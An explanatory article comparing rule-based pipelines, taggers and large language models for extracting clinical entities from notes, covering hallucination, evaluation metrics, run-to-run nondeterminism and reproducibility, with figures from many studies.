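# Hallucination risk when large language models replace rule-based extraction of clinical entities

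## What clinical entity extraction is and how each kind of system does it

Clinical entity extraction finds the diagnoses, symptoms, drugs, doses, procedures and test results that clinicians mention in free text and turns them into a structured record that a computer can search, count and check. Much of a patient's history exists only as prose, in admission notes, discharge summaries and radiology reports. Programmers first extracted it with dictionaries and hand-written patterns. Later, researchers trained statistical models on notes that people had marked up. Since about 2022, many have instead given the note to a large language model, a general-purpose text generator, and asked it to list what the note contains. Hospitals and research groups are now replacing the older programs with language models or running the two together. The main worry is hallucination, a broad term for model output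 that the note, or the required list of codes, does not support.

### One line of a note and its record

Take an invented line from a discharge note, under the heading "HOSPITAL COURSE:".

> Denies chest pain. Father had MI at 52. Started metoprolol 25 mg PO BID for HTN. Allergic to penicillin.

MI means myocardial infarction, or heart attack, "PO BID" means by mouth twice a day, and HTN means hypertension. Metoprolol slows the heart and lowers blood pressure. A correct record of the line has five entries.

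| Span | Entity type | Attributes | Normalised form |
|---|---|---|---|
| chest pain | symptom | negated; patient; current | chest pain |
| MI | diagnosis | affirmed; father; at age 52 | myocardial infarction |
| metoprolol | drug | 25 mg; by mouth; twice a day; newly started | metoprolol |
| HTN | diagnosis | affirmed; patient; current | hypertension |
| penicillin | allergy | affirmed; patient; ongoing | allergy to penicillin |

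A span is the exact stretch of characters that mentions the entity. For example, "chest pain" occupies characters 8 to 17 of the line. Spans let a person or a program check an entry against the note. The 2009 i2b2 challenge, a US contest in extracting medication data from discharge summaries, required them for every field. *Extracting Medication Information from Discharge Summaries* (Halgrim, Xia and colleagues, 2010) includes a sample in which a patient "took a sublingual Nitroglycerin without relief". The correct entry places the drug at word 0 of line 58 and the reason for taking it, "vague chest discomfort", at words 0 to 2 of line 56. Where the note gives no dose, the entry has "nm", for "not mentioned".

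Attributes qualify an entity by recording details such as how much of a drug was given, whether a finding is present or absent, whose condition it is, and when it happened. *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) uses four entity types (problems, tests, drugs and other treatments) and 16 kinds of modifier. In its largest training set, 1,292 notes from UT Physicians, annotators attached 46,218 negations to 85,457 problems. A program that extracted every problem but ignored negation would wrongly record about half of them as present.

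Normalisation converts different ways of writing the same thing, such as "HTN", "hypertension" and "high blood pressure", into a single standard form. This is often a terminology code, which identifies a concept in a controlled vocabulary. For example, essential hypertension is I10 in ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases.

### Rules

A rule-based pipeline breaks extraction into small steps, and splitting the note into sections usually comes early. Halgrim and colleagues used a regular expression (a formal pattern for matching text) to find lines that open with capitalised words and a colon, then kept the headings that recur. Headings matter because a drug listed under "ALLERGIES" is not one the patient takes, and the 2009 contest excluded such mentions. In the invented line, the allergy appears under "HOSPITAL COURSE", so the heading doesn't identify penicillin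 as an allergy, and another rule has to match the words "allergic to".

Dictionary lookup then finds the entities. MetaMap, a program of the US National Library of Medicine in use since 1994, matches text to the UMLS Metathesaurus, a large merged collection of medical vocabularies. As Aronson and Lang (2010), in *An overview of MetaMap*, describe it, the program cuts the text into phrases, generates variants of each word, retrieves every Metathesaurus string that matches part of a phrase, and scores each candidate:

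score = 1000 × (centrality + variation + 2 × coverage + 2 × cohesiveness) / 6

Centrality is 1 if the candidate matches the phrase's main word and 0 if not. Variation measures how close the matched word forms are. Coverage measures how much of the phrase the candidate accounts for, and cohesiveness measures how unbroken the run of matched words is. A perfect match scores 1000.

Aronson and Lang describe ambiguity as perhaps the program's greatest weakness, and short abbreviations are an example. Release notes from the National Library of Medicine list seven candidates for the input "tx", including Texas, Turkmenistan, a therapeutic procedure and a gene, all with the maximum score of 1000. The "MI" in the invented line could just as easily mean Michigan.

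Rule-based systems can extract doses, routes and frequencies without a medical dictionary. A regular expression for a number followed by "mg", "mcg" or "ml" finds "25 mg", and a short list of abbreviations covers "PO" and "BID".

Negation is one of the attributes left to extract, and the classic tool for it is NegEx, which Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001) built from 35 phrases and two patterns in *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries*. NegEx marks a finding as absent if a negation phrase stands before or after it with at most five words between them, as in the easy case "denies chest pain". It skips phrases that only look like negations, such as "not ruled out".

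A harder example from the same paper is "The chest X-ray showed no infiltrates and EKG revealed sinus tachycardia". Only four words separate "no" from "sinus tachycardia", so the five-word rule, taken literally, would mark the tachycardia absent too. On 1,235 findings from discharge summaries, physicians agreed with 84.5% of the negations NegEx assigned, and NegEx identified 77.8% of the findings the physicians judged absent.

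*ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007) extended the method to identify when a condition occurred and whose it is. By default, it treats each condition as affirmed, recent and the patient's own. A trigger word such as "father" changes the default for the conditions after it, until the sentence ends or a word like "patient" appears. The heart attack at 52 is therefore attributed to the father. The test set of 90 emergency department reports contained 1,620 conditions, of which only eight belonged to someone other than the patient. ConText caught four of them. Eight cases are too few to measure accuracy reliably, but each miss puts a relative's disease in the patient's record.

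cTAKES, which the Mayo Clinic developed as open-source software, chains such steps together, with dictionary lookup for the entities and NegEx for negation. Its lookup does not match misspelled words, as *Automated SNOMED CT concept and attribute relationship detection* notes, so "metoprlol" would simply vanish from the record. It is still in use. In *Meniscus Tear Morphology and Patient Demographics as Predictors of Treatment*, published in March 2026, researchers fed it a custom vocabulary that they had compiled from 1,000 MRI reports.

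### Taggers

A tagger replaces most of the hand-written patterns by learning from notes in which people have marked the entities. It then labels the words of a new note and writes no text of its own. In the usual scheme, B marks the first word of an entity, I marks a word that continues it, and O marks a word outside any entity. The third sentence of the invented line is labeled like this.

| Started | metoprolol | 25 | mg | PO | BID | for | HTN |
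|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | B-drug | B-dose | I-dose | B-route | B-frequency | O | B-diagnosis |

Most recent clinical taggers build on BERT, a neural network that represents each word using the words on both sides of it. A final layer turns that representation into a score for every label on the list, and the program outputs the highest-scoring labels. Because the labels are attached to words in the text, they also show where each entity starts and ends.

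Labels alone do not connect the dose to the drug. Halgrim and colleagues connected them with a simple rule that links each field to the nearest drug name before it, unless the next drug name is much closer. On F1, a measure explained below, the links scored 95.3% when the fields came from human annotators and 80.8% when they came from the classifiers. Attributes such as negation can come from a second model, from rules like NegEx, or from the label list itself. For example, *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (Han, Yagahara and colleagues, 2026) uses a Japanese collection of case reports with 113 entity categories, including separate labels for a patient's condition and another person's condition.

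A related design chooses entities from a fixed list instead of marking words in the note. *Understanding Tradeoffs in Clinical Text Extraction* (2026) includes a BERT-type classifier that gives each of 1,078 diagnoses, 344 procedures and 555 medications a probability for the whole note. The classifier reports no spans and cannot output a diagnosis outside the 1,078.

### Language models

A language model continues text. The user supplies a prompt that contains the note, an instruction and a description of the wanted format. The model then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a piece of one. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the step until the model produces a token that ends the answer. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

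P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Large language models can extract clinical entities without a clinical training set. Agrawal, Hegselmann and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Clinical Information Extractors* that the GPT-3 models of the time could extract clinical information from an instruction and at most a few examples, and that they outperformed earlier methods given equally little training data.

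Han and colleagues wrote a typical prompt. It contains the sentence, a list of 109 permitted labels, and instructions to copy the shortest original expression, leave out what is absent, and return an empty list if there is nothing to report. The model answers in JSON, a common text format for structured data. For the invented line, the answer might open with `[{"label": "symptom", "text": "chest pain", "negated": true}`. When the model reaches the dose of metoprolol, the token "25" should get nearly all the probability, since "25 mg" is in the prompt. The token "50" also gets some, because 50 mg is another ordinary dose of the drug and nothing in the procedure rules it out.

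Rules and taggers choose from the words of the note and a fixed list of labels or dictionary entries, whereas a language model can write any string. A tagger may miss the penicillin allergy or attribute the father's heart attack to the patient, but it cannot extract atorvastatin from a note that never mentions it. A dictionary lookup may read "MI" as Michigan instead of myocardial infarction, but the code it returns exists. A language model can make all of these mistakes and two others. It can produce an invented entity, which is an extracted item that the note does not support, or a nonexistent code, which is an identifier that is not in the required release of the terminology.

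Constrained decoding blocks, at each step, any token that would break a formal description of the output. It can hold the label to the permitted list, but it usually leaves the text field open, so a model can still invent text. *Clinical Information Extraction From Notes of Veterans With Lymphoid Malignancies* reports this problem with FLAN-T5, a small and now old Google model, which made up snippets that were not in the notes. The model also found only 263 of 1,347 mentions of a diagnosis.

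The same freedom is why people want to use these models. In one pass, a language model can expand "HTN" to "hypertension", attach a dose to its drug and attribute a heart attack to the patient's father. A rule-based system needs a dictionary, a linking rule and an algorithm such as ConText to do the same.

A drawback of writing out the answer is that it can exceed a length limit. Han and colleagues fine-tuned nine language models, training them further on marked-up examples, and first capped each answer at 900 tokens. Depending on the model, the answers for 79 to 87 of the 433 test sentences hit the cap, and those sentences held about half of all the entities. All but the smallest model found 57–59% of the entities in those sentences, compared with 91–94% in the rest. A tagger has no such limit because it doesn't write out a list.

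### Measuring the output

Nearly every study uses the same three measures. Precision is the share of extracted items that are correct. Recall, which clinicians often call sensitivity, is the share of true items that the system found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a system returns chest pain, MI, metoprolol and aspirin for the invented line. Three of the four entries are right, so precision is 3/4, or 0.75. The correct record has five entries, so recall is 3/5, or 0.60. F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35, which is about 0.67.

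F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either one is low. In *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction*, Martin, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran open models on notes from a Calgary hospital. The smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, had a mean recall of 0.97 and a mean precision of 0.4. It found almost every condition, but six in ten of those it reported were wrong. Those two figures give an F1 of about 0.57, while their simple average is 0.69.

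These scores depend on what counts as a match. Under exact matching, as Hu and colleagues define it, the entity type and both boundaries must agree. Under relaxed matching, the type must agree but the spans need only overlap. *Understanding Tradeoffs in Clinical Text Extraction* adds two looser tests. One accepts any two strings that are at least 60% similar, based on how many letters would have to change to turn one into the other. By that formula "hypotension" and "hypertension" are 83% similar, so the test would accept low blood pressure as a match for high blood pressure. The other uses a second language model to judge whether two terms have the same clinical meaning. Scores from that judge differed from exact-match scores by 40–50%. The sample was small, at 449 discharge summaries, and its answer key came from hospital coding tables, not from the notes.

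Precision does not measure the rate of hallucination, because exact matching counts both an invented mention of aspirin and a span one word too long as one false positive. The reference annotations can also be wrong. Hu and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found a 7.5% annotation error rate, with models picking up entities that the human annotators had missed. Someone has to read the false positives and separate the inventions from the other errors to find out how often a model hallucinates.

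With those cautions, how language models compare with taggers currently depends mostly on whether they have been fine-tuned. Han and colleagues measured a relaxed F1 of about 0.84 for two BERT taggers and 0.337 for the best language model working from a prompt alone. After fine-tuning, and when allowed to give long answers, the eight larger models reached 0.882 to 0.914. The prompt-only figure probably understates language models' ability, since the study tested only open-weight models (those anyone can download) and the 109 labels follow conventions that a prompt barely conveys.

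Hu and colleagues also found that fine-tuned large language models outscored BERT, by about one point of exact F1 on notes from hospitals in the training data (0.932 against 0.921) and by seven points on notes from other hospitals, but BERT ran 5 to 28 times faster. The accuracy result does not hold everywhere. In *Clinical named entity recognition in the Portuguese language*, de Almeida, da Silva and colleagues (2026) got their best F1 (0.76) from a multilingual BERT model.

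### Where the data go

*Operationalizing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Data Extraction* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) lists epidemiological research, quality improvement and clinical decision support as uses of extracted data. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Chen, Maddali and colleagues, 2026) adds screening patients for studies and maintaining disease registries. How much a mistake matters depends on how the data is used. In a registry of ten thousand patients, one wrong entry barely changes an average, though a consistent mistake will bias the result. In decision support, a single wrong entry can do harm. Prescribing software checks new orders against the allergy list, so a false penicillin allergy steers doctors away from a whole family of antibiotics, perhaps to a drug that works less well, until somebody corrects the record. If the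 extraction misses metoprolol and a doctor later prescribes verapamil, which also slows the heart, the software can't detect the interaction and gives no warning.

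## The case for keeping rule-based extraction

When a rule-based pipeline adds a false penicillin allergy to a patient's record, a programmer can rerun the note, see which pattern matched which words, and correct it. The programmer can then run the corrected program on the whole archive and compare the old and new output to find every record that changed. A programmer who fixes the same error by rewording a language model's prompt can make that comparison too, but the new wording may also change answers unrelated to penicillin, and the programmer can't trace those changes to a line of code.

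Supporters of rule-based extraction also argue that a dictionary lookup cannot output anything outside its dictionary, always produces the same record from the same note, and runs on an ordinary computer.

### Traceable output on an ordinary computer

Culhane (2025), in *Use of a Novel Natural Language Processing Utility to Extract Structured Data*, argues for rule-based extraction from a clinical researcher's point of view. Language models save labour, but Culhane objects that they can return fictitious results and calls them a "black box" because nobody can investigate how they reached a result. Culhane's own rule-based program, NoteLP, searches the notes for a word root such as "delir" and collects every occurrence with the words around it. It then sorts the occurrences using a library of phrases. "Admitted with" marks a current condition, "history of" an old one, "no evidence of" an absent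 one and "suspected" one that doctors are still investigating. Another category is for terms that match the search but mean something else, such as the antibody lupus anticoagulant in a search for the disease lupus.

When the library doesn't cover an occurrence, NoteLP puts it on a list for a person to classify, and the answer goes into the library. A language model would classify an unfamiliar phrase whether or not it had grounds to.

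On 11 conditions, NoteLP had a mean sensitivity of 0.98 and a mean specificity (the share of patients without the condition whom it correctly left out) of 0.94. The diagnosis codes already in the hospital's database scored 0.65 and 0.93. These figures probably overstate the accuracy of the rules, because a person classified whatever the library could not. Also, for every condition, the number of patients in the accuracy comparison equals the number whose notes contained the search term, so patients whose notes used another word for the disease seem to have been left out.

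The hardware argument is easier to confirm. NoteLP's first pass through 890,000 notes takes about a minute on a desktop PC. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) timed several systems on the related task of removing names, dates and other identifying details from notes. Regular expressions processed 49 notes in under a second. Eight language models, accessed through Amazon's cloud service, took from 3.3 minutes to just over an hour and cost between $0.0009 and $0.044 a note, though they were more accurate than the purpose-built systems on the study's main set of notes. At those prices, one pass through Culhane's 890,000 notes would cost roughly $800 to $39,000. Extraction should cost less, because an extraction model writes only a list, while a de-identification model has to reproduce the whole note.

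A few thousand dollars is small compared with the salary of the person who writes the rules, so cost alone rarely decides which system to use. Hardware matters more when a hospital has no graphics processors and is not allowed to send notes off-site. *Utilizing large language models and natural language processing to classify ischemia status*, a study of cardiac stress-test reports from a large US healthcare system, makes this point about the public sector. The study validated both a language model and a rule-based system, found both accurate enough, and reported that the rule-based system is now in operational use.

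### The Polish children's hospital

*Balancing Natural Language Processing Accuracy and Normalisation in Extracting Medical Insights* (Tworek, Bargieł and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest comparison that supports rule-based extraction. It used the medical summaries of 1,679 children with allergic diseases at a rehabilitation hospital in Ameryka, Poland. Three doctors wrote the summaries in Polish, without templates and in very different styles. The first doctor averaged 81 words a summary and the third 259.

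The team wrote a separate method for each item. For age and sex they used patterns in spaCy, an open-source text-processing library, and searched only the first six words, where all three doctors put both facts. The summaries rarely state the child's sex outright, but Polish grammar indicates it, since a male patient is "pacjent", a female patient is "pacjentka", and verbs and adjectives change to match. For skin lesions they compiled a dictionary of about a dozen shortened words. For drugs they compared every word with a database of drugs sold in Poland and accepted any pair at least 80% similar, to allow for typing errors and Polish word endings.

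They compared these with two language models small enough for a hospital to run itself, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 7B. They prompted the models to answer only from the summary and to return "None" for anything missing.

| Item | Rules | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, to the month | above 0.950 for each doctor | 0.928, 0.839, 0.733 | 0.808, 0.406, 0.160 |
| Sex | above 0.980 for each doctor | 0.989, 0.975, 0.973 | 0.983, 0.969, 0.893 |
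| Skin lesions | 0.693, 0.733, 0.973 | 0.876, 0.720, 0.973 | about 0.7 |
| Drugs (mean score) | 0.843 | 0.858 | 0.609 |

Where a cell has three figures, they are the accuracies for the first, second and third doctor.

The large gap on age comes from one piece of notation. The doctors wrote five years and four months as "5 4/12" or sometimes "5 i 4/12". A rule can match both with a single pattern made of a whole number, an optional "i" (Polish for "and"), and a number over 12. The models often dropped the fraction and returned 5. When the team counted only whole years, Gemma's accuracy on the third doctor's summaries rose from 0.160 to 0.880 and Llama's from 0.733 to 0.933. A few months matter little in the record of a 12-year-old but a lot in that of a baby with a food allergy. Gemma's mean error on the third doctor's summaries was more than nine months, while the rules' worst mean error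 was under two months.

The models extracted patients' sex nearly as well as the rules did, but one entered "F" with the explanation that the summary contained nothing about sex and the choice was "based on the common gender for a 13-year-old". The prompt had specified "None" for such cases. A rule that finds no gendered word returns nothing. In another reply, a model listed cream and cottage cheese among the child's drugs. Those words presumably appeared in the summary, so the model mislabeled them rather than inventing them, but a lookup in a list of marketed drugs would probably reject cottage cheese. Tworek and colleagues present these replies as extreme examples and give no count of them.

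Both models date from the first half of 2024 and were small even then, so their scores are out of date. The comparison also favored the age rules, which the team wrote after reading how these three doctors recorded ages. The instructions they list for the models don't explain "4/12". A current model would probably read it correctly, and one extra line in the prompt might have been enough in 2024.

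### Where the rules fell short

On skin lesions, the rules did clearly worse than Llama for the first doctor, 0.693 against 0.876. Tworek and colleagues examined the errors and found that this doctor used terms missing from the dictionary. They say such errors are easy to correct by adding the words, but somebody has to notice them first. A lookup that meets an unknown word returns nothing, just as it does for a child with clear skin. The dictionary was built from 70 summaries by each doctor, and it still missed enough terms to fail on about three in ten of the first doctor's patients. It would need checking and extending again whenever a new doctor joined or an existing one changed their wording.

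The paper concludes that rules outperformed the language models on age, sex and skin changes, but its figures for skin changes don't support this. Averaged over the three doctors, the rules scored 0.80 and Llama 0.86.

Llama scored slightly higher on drug names, 0.858 against 0.843, without anyone having to compile a list. The difference is too small to rank the two. The score is also the average of how close the number of extracted drugs is to the true number and what share of the true drugs the system found. If a child takes two drugs, a system that finds only one scores (1/2 + 1/2) / 2 = 0.5, while a system that finds one and makes up another scores (2/2 + 1/2) / 2 = 0.75. Because making up a drug can raise the score, the result cannot show which method is safer.

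The drug lookup also weakens the claim that rules put nothing false into a record. Prednizon and prednizolon are the Polish names of two different steroids, and are 90% similar by the kind of letter comparison the team used. With a threshold of 80%, a summary that mentions only one of them could produce the other. The output will always be a real drug on the Polish market, but it may not be one the child takes. A stricter threshold would prevent this but would also miss more of the inflected and misspelled names.

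The age and sex rules were also not quite as transparent as the argument for rules assumes. They relied on spaCy's analysis of Polish grammar, which comes from a trained statistical model, and accuracy changed somewhat with the size of that model. The output is repeatable, but a programmer tracing a wrong answer may find that it came from a neural network.

Rules had a clearer advantage in another comparison, from Austria, on a different kind of task. Wiesmüller, Kreiner and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-preserving augmentation of structured telehealth activity data in diabetes patients*, looked for physical activity in messages that people with diabetes had typed into a telehealth system. They wrote 54 patterns for types of exercise and compared them with Mistral 7B, another small model, on 1,000 hand-marked notes. Both had F1 scores of at least 0.84 at extraction. The systems then had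 to merge what they found with the patient's own exercise log. If the log has a 40-minute walk and the message mentions a 30-minute walk, the program should correct the entry; if the message mentions a swim, it should add one. The rules scored 0.73 on this task and Mistral scored 0.37. Merging follows explicit conditions, which are easy to write as code.

Wiesmüller and colleagues also tried GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, on 100 synthetic notes. It beat Mistral but did not consistently beat the patterns. The test put GPT-4.1 at a disadvantage because Mistral had written the notes and the team reused the prompts that had worked best for Mistral. The patterns needed far less computing time, but they took longer to develop than the prompts and required close knowledge of the data. Language models, by contrast, matched or beat rule-based extraction on lung scan reports in *Who labels best*.

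### Whether the same note gives the same record

A fixed program with a fixed dictionary gives the same output for the same note every time. A language model often doesn't, even with its temperature set to zero, though many people expect it to. Temperature controls how the software picks each token. Above zero, it draws at random according to the probabilities. At zero, it always takes the most probable token, which engineers call greedy decoding. This removes the random draw, but the probabilities can still differ slightly between runs, because computers round when they add and the order of the additions can change.

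A computer stores a number to a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation, so the order of additions can change the sum. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. Then 1230 + 4 is 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 is 1238, which rounds to 1240. Language models do billions of such additions, and although they keep more digits, the order can still change the result.

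That matters because the additions don't always come in the same order. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the graphics processor splits up the sums. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identified this as the main cause. The calculation is repeatable for a given batch, but users can't control who else is sending requests at the same time.

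The rounding differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable. The model may then pick a different token, and since it computes every later token from the ones before it, the rest of the answer may change too. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

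An extraction prompt allows a model fewer plausible outputs than a request for a biography. Rounding error will not change 25 mg of metoprolol to 50 mg in the invented line from the discharge note. The choice between writing "HTN" and "hypertension", or between listing and skipping a doubtful symptom, may be much closer, and so easier for rounding error to change.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, tested whether two small models that a hospital could run itself gave the same answer each time they received the same prompt. They ran Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, both compressed to four bits per weight, on one consumer graphics card. Their three clinical prompts asked for a treatment choice, the most urgent action for a deteriorating patient, and a single laboratory value from a note. They ran each prompt on each model at temperature zero, with and without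 a fixed random seed, and repeated each of the 12 combinations 20 times. When the server handled one request at a time, every combination gave the same answer all 20 times.

They then repeated the test with one to three other requests running alongside, as on a shared server. Four of the 12 combinations now gave more than one answer. The smaller model varied on the urgent-action prompt and the larger one on the treatment prompt, but the laboratory value never changed. Fixing the seed did not prevent the variation. The three versions of the urgent-action answer included the same action but differed in wording and in the type of shock they gave as the cause.

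That result is reassuring for extraction, but it covers only one kind of value and 20 repeats. *Text mining methods for automated data extraction from health technology assessment reports* tested real documents and found more variation. A language model extracted 840 values from official assessments of medicines and was run again later on the same files. Nineteen values differed. Five differed only in word order or punctuation, but 14, or 1.7% of all the values, had a different meaning, including which comparator treatment the assessment had used. At that rate, rerunning the extraction for a registry of 100,000 values would unintentionally change the meaning of about 1,700 of them.

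Results from stronger models on commercial servers also vary between runs. Palacios and colleagues ran three of their de-identification set-ups five times each on ten notes containing 1,758 identifying items. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range model from Anthropic, was nearly stable in a single pass at temperature zero, with F1 between 0.905 and 0.910. Its count of wrongly removed items still ranged from 310 to 329, so at least 19 decisions differed between those two runs. When a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, reviewed the first one's work, F1 ranged from 0.890 to 0.942 and wrong removals from 116 to 327. Part of that variation may come from random sampling, since the cloud service does not let users set a temperature for Opus 4.8. The team also point to requests running on different hardware, and note that the service offers no seed.

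The results so far are for temperature zero, and higher settings can make extraction much less consistent. In their main experiment, Bellibatlu and colleagues ran the two models on de-identified patient records in a test environment, five times per task. At a temperature of 0.05, neither model changed a code, value or dose between runs. At 0.7, Llama did so in 28 of the 43 tasks in which it wrote to the record, though Qwen still did not. One blood pressure of 118/77 was recorded in three ways: as "118/77" under the code for systolic pressure, as 118 under the code for diastolic pressure, and as 77 under the diastolic code. Only the last is correct, and it leaves out the systolic value. A hospital that extracts data at a chat program's default settings can expect some variation of this kind.

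### What it takes to make a language model repeatable

Engineers have largely solved run-to-run variation for people who run their own models. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the additions happen in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a separate speed test, a run that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the rewritten calculations.

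Later work has reduced the slowdown from deterministic inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, that an operator turns on with one option. It made the server 34% slower on average, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) reports the same guarantee at 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal delay per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. *BlockLock* (2026) describes a way to make only the requests that need it deterministic, which would suit a hospital that wants repeatable extraction but doesn't need repeatable chatbot answers.

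A "deterministic" setting doesn't guarantee repeatable results, though. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, a similar program, give bit-for-bit identical token scores when the server splits up or caches a request differently. With Llama 3.1 8B, most configurations passed every test, but with Gemma 3 4B, every configuration failed in all four kinds of test. This is a much stricter test than comparing extracted records, because a mismatch in the scores usually doesn't change the chosen token. Still, a hospital has to test repeatability on the model it uses. Qin and colleagues' own engine passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, but it runs slower than the ordinary modes.

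Customers of a commercial service can't install any of this, and the model itself may change. Palacios and colleagues list the exact identifier of every model they called, but warn that the provider can update the model behind an identifier without changing the identifier. They therefore describe their results as valid for the service as it ran between 30 May and 28 June 2026. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) give the same warning in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, and cite a check of 18 papers that had used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five papers had materials complete enough to run, and none of those five had results that could be fully reproduced.

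Downloading a model and keeping the file fixes the weights, but several other things need pinning with it.

- **Compression.** When Bellibatlu and colleagues reran Qwen at eight bits per weight instead of four, it stopped sending orders to the wrong address and more often failed to send them consistently at all, in 12 tasks of 22 against 4 of 20.
- **The program that runs the model.** *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) includes a test in which one 7-billion-parameter model scored 78.6% on school mathematics problems under two programs and 74.1% under another. For Llama 3.1 8B the largest difference was only 0.2 points.
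- **The hardware.** *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) adds the number and version of the graphics processors to the list of things that change the output.

Rules also need fixed versions. Culhane's library grows with each search, and a new release of a medical vocabulary can change what a lookup returns, so the same note may give a different record next year. But with rules, the hospital makes these changes itself, can see exactly what they are, and can go back to the old version.

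How much reproducibility matters depends on who will ask for the record again. *A review for navigating the trade-offs* notes that in drug-safety monitoring, regulators require consistent results before a company may rely on a system, and it recommends running an open model locally, locking its version, and logging every prompt. For a one-off research dataset, it may be enough to run the model once and save the output with the note, the prompt and the date. An auditor can then compare the output with the note, even if nobody can reproduce it. But the auditor still can't trace a wrong entry to the rule behind it, even if a deterministic server makes the model give the same answer every time.

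## The case for replacing rules with a language model

A programmer can trace a wrong entry to the rule that produced it, but an entry is often missing because no rule covers it. People who want to replace rules with language models start from gaps like those in the Polish skin-lesion dictionary. Clinicians misspell, abbreviate and paraphrase, and often rely on the previous sentence for part of the meaning. Most of these variants appear in a language model's training text, so a hospital can describe what it wants to extract without listing every way of writing it. Supporters also expect the same description to work at other hospitals and in other languages, and they point out that the models have improved quickly with no effort from the hospital.

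### Wording that no list covers

*Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* compares phrase lists with a language model on documents about medical devices, not clinical notes. To identify devices tested at several sites, the researchers searched for phrases such as "multiple centers" and "multi-site" and counted any document that contained one as a yes. The list agreed with human annotators 72% of the time and the language model 94%. The list would miss a document that names three hospitals but uses none of the phrases. On a device's software features, which people can describe in many ways, agreement was 37% for the list and 76% for the model. The list did slightly better on the body part, 88% against 83%, presumably because a few words cover most cases. The researchers chose their phrases from prior knowledge, and someone who had studied the documents first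 could probably have written better ones.

*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information* reports that, in Japanese primary care notes, language models also markedly outperformed regular expressions on items that doctors word in many different ways. *Who labels best* found that language models matched or beat rules even on lung-scan reports that all followed one template, which should have suited pattern matching.

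Language models have a large advantage where the meaning of a string depends on the words around it. Palacios and colleagues tested de-identification systems on 100 notes from the children's cancer service at Texas Children's Hospital in Houston, in which three annotators had marked 5,322 identifying details. Regular expressions alone found 57.4% of them, with a precision of 96.4%. TiDE, a Stanford system that combines a tagger with patterns, found 75.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, when prompted, found 96.0% with a precision of 88.3%. TiDE found fewer than half of the phone numbers, and the four best language models found on average 49 percentage points more of them than TiDE did. Staff write pager codes and internal extensions in forms that the patterns don't cover, but the surrounding words make clear what they are.

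Sonnet still missed 211 details, and 61 of those were local, such as "TCH" for the hospital's own name. A model has no way to determine that a hospital counts these as identifying unless the prompt includes this. When the team added four such categories to the prompt, the 61 misses fell to 13. Precision also fell, from 0.881 to 0.807, because the model began to remove ordinary clinical content. Adding a list of things to leave alone, such as clock times and drug doses, raised precision to 0.829.

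The team did this without writing code or retraining a model, but someone had to read the errors and add lines to a list, as they would to maintain a dictionary. They tested the new prompts on the same notes they had used to develop them, so the gain on new notes may be smaller.

### Moving to another hospital

Shimizu, Nishiyama and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Cross-Hospital Deployment of Natural Language Processing Systems*, tested how well models trained to find disease names in one kind of Japanese text find them in another. They fine-tuned a BERT tagger and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on published case reports, then ran both on 100 progress notes, the entries doctors make during a patient's stay. Ten physicians wrote these notes for the study, each rewriting the same ten exam-style cases the way they write notes in their own practice.

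| | BERT | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on case reports | 73.7 | 78.4 |
| F1 on progress notes | 59.8 | 69.8 |
| Precision on progress notes | 51.8 | 70.8 |
| Recall on progress notes | 70.7 | 68.9 |

Both models found about the same share of the diseases, but BERT wrongly marked far more items. For every 100 disease names in the progress notes, BERT correctly marked about 71 and wrongly marked another 66 items, while Llama correctly marked 69 and wrongly marked 28. BERT's errors included "tumor markers" and "platelets", which are not diseases. In a sentence about a haemoglobin of 8.1 and a nutritional disorder, it marked "Hb8" and missed the disorder.

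Shimizu and colleagues suggest that Llama's original training included more varied text. Its scores also varied less from one physician to another. They varied more between clinical cases and fell sharply on some, so a new writing style lowered them less than a new set of diseases did.

The test has two weaknesses. The progress notes were imitations, though working doctors wrote them, and the BERT model was a general Japanese one. A version trained on medical text would have performed better.

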